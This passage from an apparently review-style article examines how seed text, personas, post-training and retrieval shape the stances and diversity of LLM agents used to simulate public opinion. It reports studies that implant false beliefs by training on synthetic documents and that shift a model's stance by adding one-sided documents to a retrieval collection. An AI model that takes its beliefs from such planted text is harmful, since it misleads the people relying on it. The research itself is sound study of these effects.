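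Every base model beat its post-trained version at emulation, and two of the post-trained models did worse than an even split. The post-trained models' answers were also 8 to 14 times as similar in wording as the base models', measured by shared two-word sequences. Post-training did improve all three models at estimation, though only negligibly for the smallest. A model can therefore describe a divided public fairly accurately and still fail to reproduce its divisions when it answers as one person after another.

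The base models beat an even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons on a measure that ignores how close two options are on the scale. The largest model had 32 billion parameters. Companies don't release base versions of their best models, so it is unknown whether the same trade-off holds for those. The questions covered only economic opinion.

Post-training also changed the size of the differences between groups. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for answers from Democrats, Republicans and four other groups, the base models reduced these differences to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Such caricature can hide a lack of variety within each group. Suppose two equally large camps of people have average stances of +0.3 and −0.3, with a variance of 0.27 inside each camp. The total variance is 0.3² + 0.27 = 0.36. If agents double the averages to +0.6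 and −0.6 and everyone within a camp has the same stance, the total variance is 0.6² + 0 = 0.36, so the stance spread still matches exactly.

Post-training can turn a slight preference into a near-certain answer because of the way it uses rewards. A common form of it maximises a reward for good answers, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. As Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain, the best solution gives an answer y the probability

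p(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(β r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and β sets how weak the penalty is. Suppose the base model gives two answers equal probability and raters like one slightly more, so that its reward is 0.1 higher. With β = 10, the preferred answer rises from 50% to 73%. With β = 50, it reaches 99.3%. A small majority among the raters can thus become near unanimity in the model.

Kim and colleagues found a preference of this kind in two public reward models, which score answers in place of human raters. The researchers compared essays that shared their main argument with other essays to essays whose main argument was unique. Skywork-Reward-V2 favoured the shared arguments in 74.7% of debates when people had written the essays, and in 72.3% when models had. ArmoRM did so in about two thirds. It is not known whether the reward models behind commercial assistants behave the same way.

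Dierking and colleagues also tested one-sided training directly. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side or the other on questions about everyday decisions that set two cultural values against each other, such as individualism and collectivism. With the simplest form of training, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, even those about work and family, two subjects excluded from the training data.

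The models also gradually lost the ability to answer from the other side when a prompt told them to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Further training on identifying the matching answer restored much of the lost ability and left the default answer mostly unchanged. Real post-training combines many goals, so the experiment can't show how much of this ability a commercial model has lost. But it suggests that narrow post-training could also limit the effect of corpus seeding, since seed text works through the prompt too.

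### Sampling that favours typical answers

A program that runs a model can make its answers more or less typical without changing the model. The main setting is the temperature T, which turns the probability pᵢ of each possible token into

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T).

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a model gives "for" 80% and "against" 20%, a temperature of 0.5 raises "for" to 94%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 67%. Many programs also use top-p sampling, which takes tokens from the most likely down until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, often 90%, and discards the rest. If "for" has a probability of 92%, this setting removes "against", so the 8% minority view never appears in the simulated answers.

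Sampling can make a narrow distribution narrower, but it can't widen an extreme one much. When a model gives one answer 99% of the probability, even a temperature of 1.5 only reduces that to about 95%. Grief-Albert and colleagues used this temperature for their post-trained models, and the answers were still far too similar. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, where it began to produce nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on every measure of meaning.

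Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely tokens to the model's confidence, and many answers stayed very similar. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this is weak evidence about sampling in general, because min-p showed no gain in diversity in the human ratings its inventors collected. The temperature experiments don't have this weakness, and they suggest that the model's own probabilities are the main source of the similarity.

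### How much a different prompt changes

A model's answers are much less fixed than the results for a single prompt suggest. *LLM Tropes* (Wright, Arora and colleagues, 2024) collected 156,240 responses to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire about economic and social views. The responses came from six open models from 2023 and 2024 (Mistral, Mixtral, Zephyr, Llama 2, Llama 3 and OLMo), each given 420 versions of the prompt that combined 21 personas with 20 wordings of the instructions. A political label alone moved Mixtral from far-left to far-right answers, while Llama 2 and OLMo moved less. Llama 3 also tended to agree with statements when it had to pick an option and to disagree more when it could write freely.

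A model's prior therefore depends on how the question is asked as well as on the model. The run without seed text has to use the same question and format as the seeded run, or a change in wording could be mistaken for an effect of the corpus.

Wright and colleagues also searched about 70,000 free-text answers for tropes, meaning justifications that recur across prompts, and found 584. On social values, 32 of them appeared in answers from far-left, mainstream and far-right personas alike. The researchers clustered answers for and against each statement separately, so a shared trope comes from answers on the same side and doesn't show that political opponents give the same reasons for opposing views. The overlap partly reflects personas that chose different answers from a list but agreed when they wrote freely. The method also discarded about 95% of sentences, including any that didn't resemble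 enough others, so it was much better at finding repetition than variety.

Asking models for variety makes their answers somewhat more diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their request for a metaphor, such as telling the model to be a poet who avoids clichés. The most effective wordings reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas. Kim and colleagues asked each model to write a set of essays with arguments as different as possible. The share of unique main arguments ranged from 45% for GPT-5.5 to 82% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 65.3% for people.

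But these were often not the arguments that people had made. A typical model covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. All five models together covered 98.1% of the arguments that several writers had made and 67.8% of those that only one writer had made. Much of the remaining variety in the models' essays did not appear in the human ones. Gemini's essays would score as more diverse than the human essays on a measure of framing variety alone, even though they left out many views that a simulated public should contain.

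Kim and colleagues also gave the models a sketch of a human writer that included the writer's main argument, biography and tone, but not the essay. When all five models received the same sketch, only 6.8% of their supporting arguments were unique. When one model received sketches of different writers who shared a main argument, an average of 18.4% were unique, compared with 41.0% for the writers themselves. The sketches left out the writers' supporting arguments, so the models had to supply their own, and they mostly supplied the same ones.

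## How seed text changes the position an agent takes

Seed text can make a group of agents more or less varied only if the agents follow it. If a model disregards the posts in its prompts, 25 agents with 25 different files will all give the model's usual answer. The context weight measures how far an agent follows its text. If the agent has stance x₀ without seed text and stance x with it, and the text itself has stance s, then

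w = (x − x₀) / (s − x₀).

Solving for x gives x = (1 − w)x₀ + ws, a weighted average of the model prior and the seed text. For Dana with the pregnancy-centre volunteer's posts, w was 0.75. If w is above 1, the agent moved past the text's position, and if w is negative, it moved away from it. The formula fails when the text agrees with the prior, because it divides by s − x₀, which is then 0. A researcher who seeds a left-leaning model with left-leaning posts therefore can't tell from the agent's stance whether the posts had any effect.

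The experiments below don't report context weights, but some of them give enough numbers to estimate one.

### Arguments placed in the prompt

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, tested how much arguments change a model's position on 107 disputed questions from ProCon, a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. The site supplied 517 human-written arguments for and 498 against. Each prompt neutrally asked the model to choose between two positions and included no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered all the questions, in six wordings with 15 runs each. Four more answered only the ten questions on which the first five disagreed most. The models, which included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Llama 3.1, came out in 2024 and 2025.

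Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to take down historic statues when it was given no arguments. It supported removal in every run when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal in 97.2% of runs when given only arguments against it. If "for" counts as +1 and "against" as −1, the context weights for the two sets of arguments are 1 and 0.94.

The effect of mixed text is harder to predict. Haiku's average stance was +0.87 when a three-to-one mix of arguments favoured removal, but only −0.19 when the mix opposed it. If every argument counted equally, these figures would be +0.5 and −0.5. A single argument can outweigh the rest. Llama 3.1 405B gave negative answers about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, in every run when all the arguments were against it. When the prompt also contained one argument in favour, the share of negative answers dropped to 6.7%.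 The average stance of an agent's posts is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a file that contains both sides, as Dana's does.

Some positions hardly moved. In 38.6% of the 575 combinations of model and question, at least 95% of the answers were already on one side when the model was given no arguments. Each of the five models in the full test had questions on which even one-sided arguments made no difference. Occasionally, answers moved in the opposite direction to the arguments. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2 percentage points more likely to support a TikTok ban when given arguments against one. Claude Opus 4 often had no initial position to measure. Without arguments, it refused to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of runs, but arguments of any kind, even balanced ones, ended the refusals. Seed text can thus give an agent a position on a question where the model alone declines to state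 one.

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) found weaker effects in five open models, the largest of which was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The prompts covered 30 historical, political and religious topics and gave three to seven one-sentence arguments for a single viewpoint on each. The model's opinion was the majority position across 50 answers. Depending on the model and prompt format, the arguments moved the model's opinion to the viewpoint they supported on 0% to 63% of topics. Most opinions stayed neutral or opposed to that viewpoint.

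The choice of viewpoints probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. When Cisneros-Velarde asked the models directly whether they agreed, without arguments, none agreed on more than one of the 30 topics, so nearly all the text argued for viewpoints the models would not otherwise express. On many of ProCon's questions, a model's answers were divided or already leaned towards the side the arguments supported. The majority rule also does not count partial movement. If a model goes from opposing a viewpoint in all its answers to opposing it in 60%, the context weight is 0.4, but the majority has not changed.

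The format of the arguments also mattered. For questions with the options "I agree" and "I disagree", the arguments usually worked better as a dialogue in which the model had already agreed with each one than as a plain paragraph. Dana's prompt resembles the dialogue because it introduces the posts as "things you have written before". The content of the arguments mattered too, since agreement fell when Cisneros-Velarde replaced them with arguments written for other questions.

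The language a corpus is written in may also affect the position an agent takes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 political issues. In disputes between countries with different languages, the models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used.

### One stated belief

Seed text rarely contains an answer to the exact question a researcher plans to ask. Chuang and colleagues measured how far a single stated belief carries over to an agent's answers on other questions. They used respondents' survey answers to build a belief network, in which two beliefs are close if people who hold one tend to hold the other. They used factor analysis, a statistical technique, to sort the 64 statements into nine groups, including one about ghosts and the supernatural and one about partisan politics.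 They gave each agent a respondent's demographic details and one of that respondent's ratings, on a scale from −3 (certainly false) to +3 (certainly true), and compared the agent's other ratings with the respondent's own.

The table shows the average error, where lower is better.

| What the agent received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 1.70 | 1.33 | 1.91 |
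| Demographics and a belief from another group | 1.67 | 1.35 | 2.16 |
| Demographics and a belief from the same group | 1.34 | 1.16 | 1.60 |
| The same, plus the answer to the question itself | 0.42 | 0.12 | 1.06 |

Giving an agent a belief held by the person it represented brought its answers closer to that person's on related questions but not on unrelated ones, where Llama became less accurate. For example, an agent told that some people can talk to the dead became more likely to agree that people can project their souls out of their bodies, but its answers on gun control came no closer to the person's. The models weren't just repeating the rating in the prompt, because GPT-3.5's error on related questions rose only from 1.34 to 1.41 when the prompt also stated the belief in reverse and so contained both a "true" and a "false".

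The related belief reduced error much less on partisan topics than it did on average. It halved GPT-3.5's error on supernatural topics, from 2.58 to 1.26, but on partisan topics the error fell only from 1.41 to 1.34, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 1.19 to 1.15. The partisan statements were factual claims, for example about the cause of global warming, so the models may have kept to what they had learned as the correct answer. The related belief could have a different effect on questions of value.

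These errors can't be converted into context weights, because an agent may follow its seed and still mispredict the opinion of a person with an unusual mix of views. But the last row suggests that the context weight is high when the seed text answers the question and much lower when the model has to infer the answer. A corpus about abortion law may therefore determine an agent's stance on abortion but leave its stance on immigration close to the model's prior.

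### Stance profiles from Reddit histories

Real posting histories can also be reduced to a short profile. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used SPINOS, a dataset of Reddit discussions that records how users' stances developed. Each agent received a user's initial stance (in favour, against or not inferrable) and stance entropy, a measure of how much that user's stance had varied.

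The researchers checked whether the agents' posts expressed the assigned stance. For each of the three labels, the F1 score combines precision P, the share of posts with that label that should have it, and recall R, the share of posts that should have the label and do:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Profiles raised macro-F1, the average F1 score across the labels, from 0.394 in the baseline to 0.682, where 1 is a perfect score. They also made changes of stance over time more realistic. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents and the real users, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical, fell from 0.259 to 0.165.

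These results are weak evidence about the effect of corpus text, because the profile contains none of the user's posts. The profile gives the position directly, and the agents still often failed to express it. Some of the shortfall may come from scoring errors, since the models that He and colleagues tested as stance scorers matched the dataset's labels on 81% to 96% of posts. An agent that had to infer its position from the posts would face a harder task.

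### Political personas and the 88–93% figure

*Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) has the largest reported effect of a prompt on political answers. Seven commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each answered 70 political questions ten times under 13 conditions, giving 63,700 responses. One condition had no persona. The other 12 used personas of 70 to 250 words that leaned economically left, economically right, libertarian or authoritarian, each in moderate, stronger and extreme versions. The system prompt explained 88% of the variance on the economic axis and 93% on the social axis, while the choice of model explained less than 3% on either.

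A share of variance depends on which prompts the researchers choose, so it is not a context weight. Suppose one persona shifts every model's position by +a and another shifts it by −a, while two models have constant offsets of +b and −b. The personas then explain a² / (a² + b²) of the variance. With b = 0.1, that is 97% if a is 0.6 but only 50% if a is 0.1. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the personas' share is high partly because they wrote the personas to cover the whole political range. They consider the small share explained by the choice of model more informative, because a model that resisted the personas would have increased it.

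Other study designs give very different shares. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) kept the persona fixed, varied only the wording of the questions, and found that the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance. The 88% and 93% also refer to scores that combine many questions, which cancels out much of the variation between individual answers. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) scored answers one by one and found that the assigned persona explained between 11% and 25% of the variance in five models. Differences between the questions explained most of the rest.

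On a scale of government from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty), the models averaged about 56 without a persona. The extreme authoritarian persona lowered the average to about 6, and the extreme libertarian one raised it by 29 points. If the personas stand for the two ends of the scale, the context weights are about 0.89 for the authoritarian persona and 0.67 for the libertarian one.

The size of a shift can be misleading because most models start on the left. On the economic axis, the extreme right-wing persona moved the models further than the extreme left-wing one, but the left-wing persona brought them closer to its end of the scale. The same problem affects the results in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), which added political labels to 200,000 invented personas. On the Political Compass Test, whose axes run from −10 to +10,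 the label "right leaning authoritarian" moved Llama 3.1 70B by 4.7 points on economics and 7.2 on social questions. The label "left leaning libertarian" moved it by only 1.0 and 1.9, but the model was already on that side. Model size also mattered. The authoritarian label moved the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 three to five times as far as the 7-billion-parameter version.

An agent's stated ideology seems to affect its answers more than anything else in its biography. It was the best biographical predictor of the answers in every model that *Framing the Narrative* (2026) analysed, in a study of ten models and ten topics. Most posts in a corpus don't state an ideology, so ordinary seed text probably has a smaller effect than these personas did. Stronger wording also doesn't always produce a more extreme position. Five of the seven models that Bućan and colleagues tested took a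 less left-wing economic position with the extreme left-wing persona than with the persona one step milder.

### Further training on documents

Training can instill a belief more firmly than a prompt can. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models believe 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news to the statement that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They stated a claim in the prompt, edited the model's parameters directly, or trained the model on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that presented the claim as true. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and one claim at a time.

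A model with the claim in its prompt readily used it, even in tasks that depended on it only indirectly. But it often abandoned the claim when the researchers told it to answer from first principles, or when a second model argued against it over four turns. The trained models usually kept to their claims in both cases, except for some of the most implausible ones. Direct editing worked poorly throughout.

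To test whether varied text matters, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed only how many different prompts had generated them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of a single description. When asked directly, models trained on paraphrases affirmed the implanted claim about as often as models trained on varied documents, but models trained on varied documents were much more likely to apply it in indirect tasks. For example, one false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, and one indirect task was to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly the ovens wear out.

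This suggests that a corpus repeating one post in different words could make an agent give the desired answer to a survey question without much effect on its related opinions. However, the claims were about facts, and the researchers note that they didn't test values. The false beliefs typically emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, far more than most people write, so the method suits a whole community's posts better than Dana's six.

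### When seed text and model prior conflict

The clearest evidence on such conflicts comes from factual questions, where it is easy to see which source an answer came from. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film, and supplied a sentence with a wrong answer. When the sentence came just before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated the wrong answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4% of the time. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% in a second test, where the conversation already contained the model's own answer before the contradicting sentence appeared.

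In the second test, a strong prior made the text even less likely to change a model's answer. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false sentence for 84.6% of the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the best-known ones. Instructions had the largest effect. When told to rely only on the document, the models followed it almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

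The wording around the seed text can therefore change the context weight as much as the seed text itself. "Answer as Dana would" prompts the model to rely on the posts, while "What do you think?" lets the prior have more influence. If a researcher asks an agent for its opinion, adds the posts and asks again in the same conversation, the second answer may stay closer to the first than it otherwise would, so the run without seed text needs a separate conversation.

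On matters of opinion, unlike fact, the model has no correct answer to fall back on, but a heavily one-sided prior may have a similar effect. The prior can also influence which passage the model follows when passages contradict each other. *Polistemics* (2026) cites earlier findings that models can favour evidence that confirms their prior, and that this tendency grows with the strength of the prior and with its distance from the new information. If Dana's model leans towards broad protection for abortion, it may give more weight to the post about the miscarriage than to the post about the scan. With a mixed file, the agent's stance would then end up nearer the prior than the balance of posts suggests.

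The prior itself can shift with the prompt. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six leading models three well-known political questionnaires and concluded that the results partly reflect the models adapting to the kind of person who seems to be asking. A stance measured with a bare survey question may therefore be the wrong x₀ for an agent with a name, an age and a job. The comparison run should keep Dana's persona and remove only the posts. A run with posts on an unrelated subject would also be useful, because extra text can change answers whatever it says. In earlier research that Jeripity Venkata cites, an irrelevant passage before a question made models drop an answer they otherwise got right in more than 60% of cases.

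### A new stance with old reasons

The experiments on opinions recorded the agents' positions as a rating, a label or a choice between two sides. They didn't record whether the agents' reasons changed, and a position can shift a lot without any new reasons. A label such as "right leaning authoritarian" contains no argument, so the model has to supply the reasons, and Kim and colleagues found that models tend to supply the same ones.

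Different models also respond to personas in similar ways. Bućan and colleagues calculated how far each persona moved each model on each question, then compared these shifts across models. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.66 to 0.81 for the extreme personas and 0.34 to 0.46 for the moderate ones. The extreme personas, which produced the largest shifts overall, thus also made the models change their answers on much the same questions. These results cover the models' positions and not their reasons, but they suggest that a model given an extreme persona fills in a familiar set of views. Bućan and colleagues found few answers that combined left-wing economics with traditional social values, or right-wing economics with progressive ones, even when the prompt asked for such a combination.

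Suppose one version of Dana receives only the line "You believe that abortion should be more restricted", and another receives the volunteer's posts. Both might score −0.3, but the first would probably argue that life begins at conception, as the model would for any agent with that line. The second might describe a woman who came to the centre because she couldn't afford a crib. If the line and the posts had the same stance, the two agents' context weights would be identical, but only the posts would add a reason.

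A researcher can separate the two effects by running each agent without seed text, with a one-line statement of the text's stance, and with the full text. The difference between the first two runs shows the effect of the stance alone. If an agent gives certain reasons only when it has the full text, and does so over repeated runs, those reasons probably come from the corpus. This comparison also works when the posts agree with the model prior and the context weight is undefined.

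## When added text narrows a group of agents and when it widens it

A corpus can shift every agent in a group without making the group more varied. If 25 copies of Dana all receive the pregnancy-centre volunteer's posts, all 25 move towards restriction. How far apart the agents' stances end up depends on how their passages differ.

### Two arguments about different simulations

The argument that seeding makes stances more alike has three premises:

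1. Agents move towards the positions in their seed text.
2. Text in a prompt makes some answers much likelier than others, so each agent's answers vary less from run to run.
3. All agents receive the same passages, or passages that take the same position on average.

If all three hold, stance spread falls. The argument that seeding makes stances more varied has four:

1. Without seed text, agents on the same model have nearly the same average stance.
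2. Agents move towards the positions in their seed text.
3. Different agents receive passages that take different positions.
4. The differences this creates are larger than the run-to-run variation that the text removes.

If these premises hold, stance spread rises. Both arguments are valid, and both assume that agents follow their text, which they often do when the text addresses the question directly. The arguments differ in their assumptions about which agents get which passages. A simulation that fills every agent's memory with results from the same search meets the conditions of the first argument, and one that gives each agent a different author's posts may meet those of the second. The last premise of the second argument is about size, so checking it requires measurements.

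### Splitting the variance

By the law of total variance, the variance of a group's stances is the sum of within-agent variance (how much each agent's answers vary between runs) and between-agent variance (how far apart the agents' average stances are).

An agent with seed text has an average stance of (1 − w)x₀ + ws̄ᵢ, where w is the context weight, x₀ the model prior and s̄ᵢ the average stance of the agent's passages. If w and x₀ are the same for everyone, only s̄ᵢ differs between agents. The total is then

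v + w² Var(s̄ᵢ),

where v is the within-agent variance.

The simplified model below uses invented numbers. Without seed text, the variance of the answers is 0.04, all of it within agents. This is about what a model produces by answering +1 in 99% of runs and −1 in the rest. Seed text lowers the within-agent variance to 0.02, and the context weight is 0.5. Half of the documents in the corpus have a stance of +0.6 and half −0.6, so the variance of document stances is 0.36.

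| What each agent receives | Within agents | Between agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No text | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| The same text as every other agent | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Text from one side, with half the agents on each side | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 4 documents drawn at random | 0.02 | 0.0225 | 0.0425 |
| 16 documents drawn at random | 0.02 | 0.0056 | 0.0256 |

All four seeded groups use the same corpus, model and context weight. Changing only the allocation moves the variance from half the unseeded value to almost three times the unseeded value.

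Random allocation does so little because opposing documents cancel out within each agent's file. With one-sided text, a file's average is always +0.6 or −0.6. With four random documents, only one agent in eight gets documents from only one side, while three in eight get two from each side and an average of 0. The average of k independent documents has a variance of 0.36/k, so the between-agent part shrinks to 0.09/k. With 16 documents, nearly every file has an average close to that of the whole corpus, so the files pull agents toward almost the same position even if no two agents have the same documents.

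In this example, seeding widens the group only if 0.09/k exceeds 0.02, the within-agent variance that the text removes. This holds for up to four random documents per agent. With five, the total variance is 0.038, slightly below the 0.04 without text. The context weight has a large effect because the formula squares it. At a weight of 1, up to 17 random documents would still widen the group. At 0.2, even one-sided files would give a total of only 0.034, so agents that barely respond to their text can become more alike even when the files should divide them.

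Posts by one author usually fall between the extremes of a random mix and a one-sided file, because people are fairly consistent but not perfectly so. If ρ is the correlation between the stances of two posts in the same file, the variance of the file's average is

0.36 × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

With ρ = 0.5, agents with 16 posts each have a total variance of 0.068, compared with 0.026 when the posts are unrelated. The total stays above 0.065 however long the files get. Long files therefore make a group of agents more alike only if the stances of the posts in each file are weakly correlated.

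The weakest assumption is that agents average their passages. If each agent always sided with the majority of its five random documents instead, it would end up 0.3 above or below the group's average, and the group would keep the full between-agent variance of 0.09. Triedman and Shmatikov's results on historic statues allow a rough check. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average stances were 1.94 apart under the two one-sided sets of arguments and 1.06 apart under the two three-to-one mixes. Averaging predicts half the first distance, or 0.97, for the mixes, so it fits fairly well, though this is one older model on one question.

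Unlike positions, reasons don't cancel each other out. Suppose the corpus has 100 posts, each with a different reason. If 25 agents share the same four posts, their prompts contain only four reasons in total. If each agent draws four posts at random, about 64 of the 100 reasons reach at least one agent, and with 16 posts each, about 99 do. Giving each agent more random posts can therefore reduce the spread of stances while increasing the variety of framings. But agents that answer in a few sentences may all choose the most familiar of the reasons available to them.

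### Whether text makes an agent's answers steadier

The worked example assumes that seed text halves the within-agent variance, but in Haiku's answers on the statues, the effect depended on the text. Without arguments, Haiku split evenly between the two sides, which gives a variance of 1 with answers scored +1 or −1. One-sided arguments reduced the variance to 0 in one direction and about 0.11 in the other. The three-to-one mix against removal left it at about 0.96, because Haiku still chose different sides in different runs. Mixed files may therefore bring agents' average stances closer together without making any single agent more predictable.

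Another way to test steadiness is to vary the temperature, which controls how random a model's sampling is. If retrieved text fixes an agent's position, temperature should matter less once the text is in the prompt. Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, tested this with about 1,100 scientific articles on Covid-19 treatments from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 116 promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and the rest followed international health standards.

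The researchers looked for words that tended to occur together and used factor analysis to find three dimensions on which the articles differed. They took the five most typical articles from both ends of each dimension, 30 in all. Four models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2.5) then answered questions on six topics at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. In the retrieval conditions, the program searched only articles from one end of a dimension, so the models received one-sided text by design.

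At every temperature, answers were closer to the articles with retrieved text than without it, and their similarity to the articles changed less as the temperature rose. Qwen2.5 followed the articles most closely, with cosine similarity staying above 0.85. A description of the ideology without articles didn't have this effect. When Salari and colleagues showed a model the ideological material but told it to stay neutral, the vocabulary of its answers moved away from the articles more than their meaning did.

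This fits the idea that text keeps a model's position stable, but the researchers didn't measure variance within an agent. They joined all the answers for one end of a dimension into a single document before comparing it with the articles. A stable similarity therefore shows that the answers as a whole changed little, but individual answers could still have varied. The standard prompts also differed in their instructions, not only in whether they included the articles. The researchers told the model to use only the articles when it had retrieval, and to use its own knowledge when it didn't.

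The results on wording are mixed too. Answers with retrieval had a lower ratio of distinct words to total words, but this may be due to their length. They were about 260 to 270 tokens long, compared with about 151 without retrieval, and the ratio falls as texts get longer because common words recur. The average uncertainty about the next token was slightly higher with retrieval. In a different task, replying to hateful posts with facts, retrieval increased the variety of words and reduced repetition in every model that *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) compared. Retrieval doesn't seem to have a single effect on vocabulary, and neither result shows whether the positions or reasons became more alike.

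### How agents end up with the same passages

Every agent can end up with the same text, usually without researchers intending it, because of how search engines rank passages and because a few people write most of a corpus.

The simplest reason agents retrieve the same documents is that their queries are similar, and adding each agent's persona to the query may change only one or two of the results. Even partial overlap can narrow the group. In the worked example, the total variance was 0.0425 when each agent received four random documents. If all agents share two of the four, it falls to 0.031, which is lower than with no text.

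Different queries can also return the same passages. Passages whose vectors lie near the centre of a collection are fairly close to everything, so a search may return them whatever the question, a problem known as hubness. *HypRAG* (2026) measured it by taking the top ten results for each of 6,980 queries on a collection of 100,000 passages. Those 69,800 results could have covered at most about 70% of the collection, but with one way of building the vectors they covered only 2.55%, or about 2,550 passages. This design was especially bad, but others can have a milder form of the problem. A researcher can detect it by counting how many agents receive each passage.

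Top results also tend to miss one side of a dispute. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, collected 3,208 contested questions from surveys and debate sites, with an average of 2.3 perspectives each. With the best combination of search method and corpus, the top five passages covered every perspective for only about 40% of the questions. When that combination found only one side, it was usually the side that agreed with the question as worded.

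Most of the missing views were in the corpus, but the search ranking had left them out of the top five passages. When Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages from several search methods on a large web collection, the pool covered every perspective for 89% of the questions. A corpus with a good balance of opinion can therefore still supply one-sided prompts to a simulation, and a researcher who checks only the corpus won't notice.

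A post that appears three times in one agent's file takes the place of other posts, which makes the file more one-sided and may set the agent apart. But a widely shared post also appears in many agents' files, which makes the agents more alike. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Koopman, 2026) cites earlier findings that repeating a passage word for word doesn't significantly change whether a model answers correctly, though it does change which source the model credits. Those findings concern facts, so they don't show whether repetition makes an opinion more persuasive to a model.

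A few prolific authors can dominate a corpus even when every post is unique. Pew Research Center (2019) found that 6% of American adults with public Twitter accounts wrote 73% of the tweets about national politics from such accounts. At that rate, an agent given four random political tweets would get about three from that 6%, on average, and fewer than one agent in a hundred would get none from them. Twitter has changed a great deal since then, but this imbalance is common on social media.

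People who write a lot also hold different opinions from everyone else. *Relationship between ideology and language in the Catalan independence context* (2026) reports that the most active users in Twitter discussions of Catalan independence were more likely to hold extreme positions, and that their opinions had lower entropy, clustering around three poles with few people in between. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) had 520 Americans discuss 20 political issues in private Reddit communities for four weeks. People who found the discussions toxic or disrespectful were more likely to post nothing, but those of them who did post wrote more. In *What a New Study Reveals About the 'Production-Consumption Gap' on Social Media*, Iyer (2025) describes a related argument that the most outspoken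 users can mislead researchers about which way the majority leans and how much opinions vary.

Agents seeded from such a corpus could therefore disagree more or less than the public does. If the prolific authors hold opposing extreme views and each agent gets one author's posts, the agents will disagree more. If each agent gets a mixture, they will all receive similar sets of posts from the same few people and could disagree less.

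Finally, the whole corpus may lean one way. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (2025) reports that the users of Twitter, now X, went from leaning Democratic to leaning Republican, particularly the frequent posters. The same sampling procedure would therefore have produced agents with different politics in 2020 and 2024. In the worked example, raising the share of documents with a stance of +0.6 from 50% to 90% lowers the variance of the document stances from 0.36 to 0.13. Agents with four random documents then have a total variance of 0.028, and the average position of their text moves from 0 to +0.48.

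A smaller lean can also have a clear effect. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), who are not the ScioMind team, added one-sided documents to a collection that already covered both sides of 42 controversial topics. Language models wrote the added documents. Human checkers examined 252 of them and judged all 252 to be supported by their sources. A program then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the top five documents for each of 210 questions.

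Without added documents, the model's average stance across the questions was +0.04 on a scale from −1 to +1. When added documents made up an average of 18.9% of the documents on each topic from the debate site ProCon, the average stance moved to +0.37 or −0.33, depending on which side they argued. A share of 6.4% moved it to +0.12 or −0.13. Four models from other companies also shifted towards the added documents, although Gemma 4 31B moved only slightly when the documents argued the "against" side.

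Retrieval magnified the imbalance. When added documents made up 18.9% of the collection, they filled 35% of the document slots in the prompts if they argued in favour and 28% if they argued against. These results are averages over different questions from a single model, so they show a shift in position and not a fall in stance spread. But every agent that searched the same collection would be pulled in the same direction.

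### Retrieval methods that keep agents apart

A researcher can easily fix some of these problems by deleting duplicates, limiting how many agents receive the same passage, and choosing authors at random before choosing posts, so that someone with 5,000 posts is no more likely to appear than someone with five. Choosing passages that differ in stance is harder, because ordinary search matches passages by topic.

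The standard method for adding variety is maximal marginal relevance, or MMR. It picks passages one at a time and gives each remaining passage d the score

λ Sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) max Sim(d, dⱼ),

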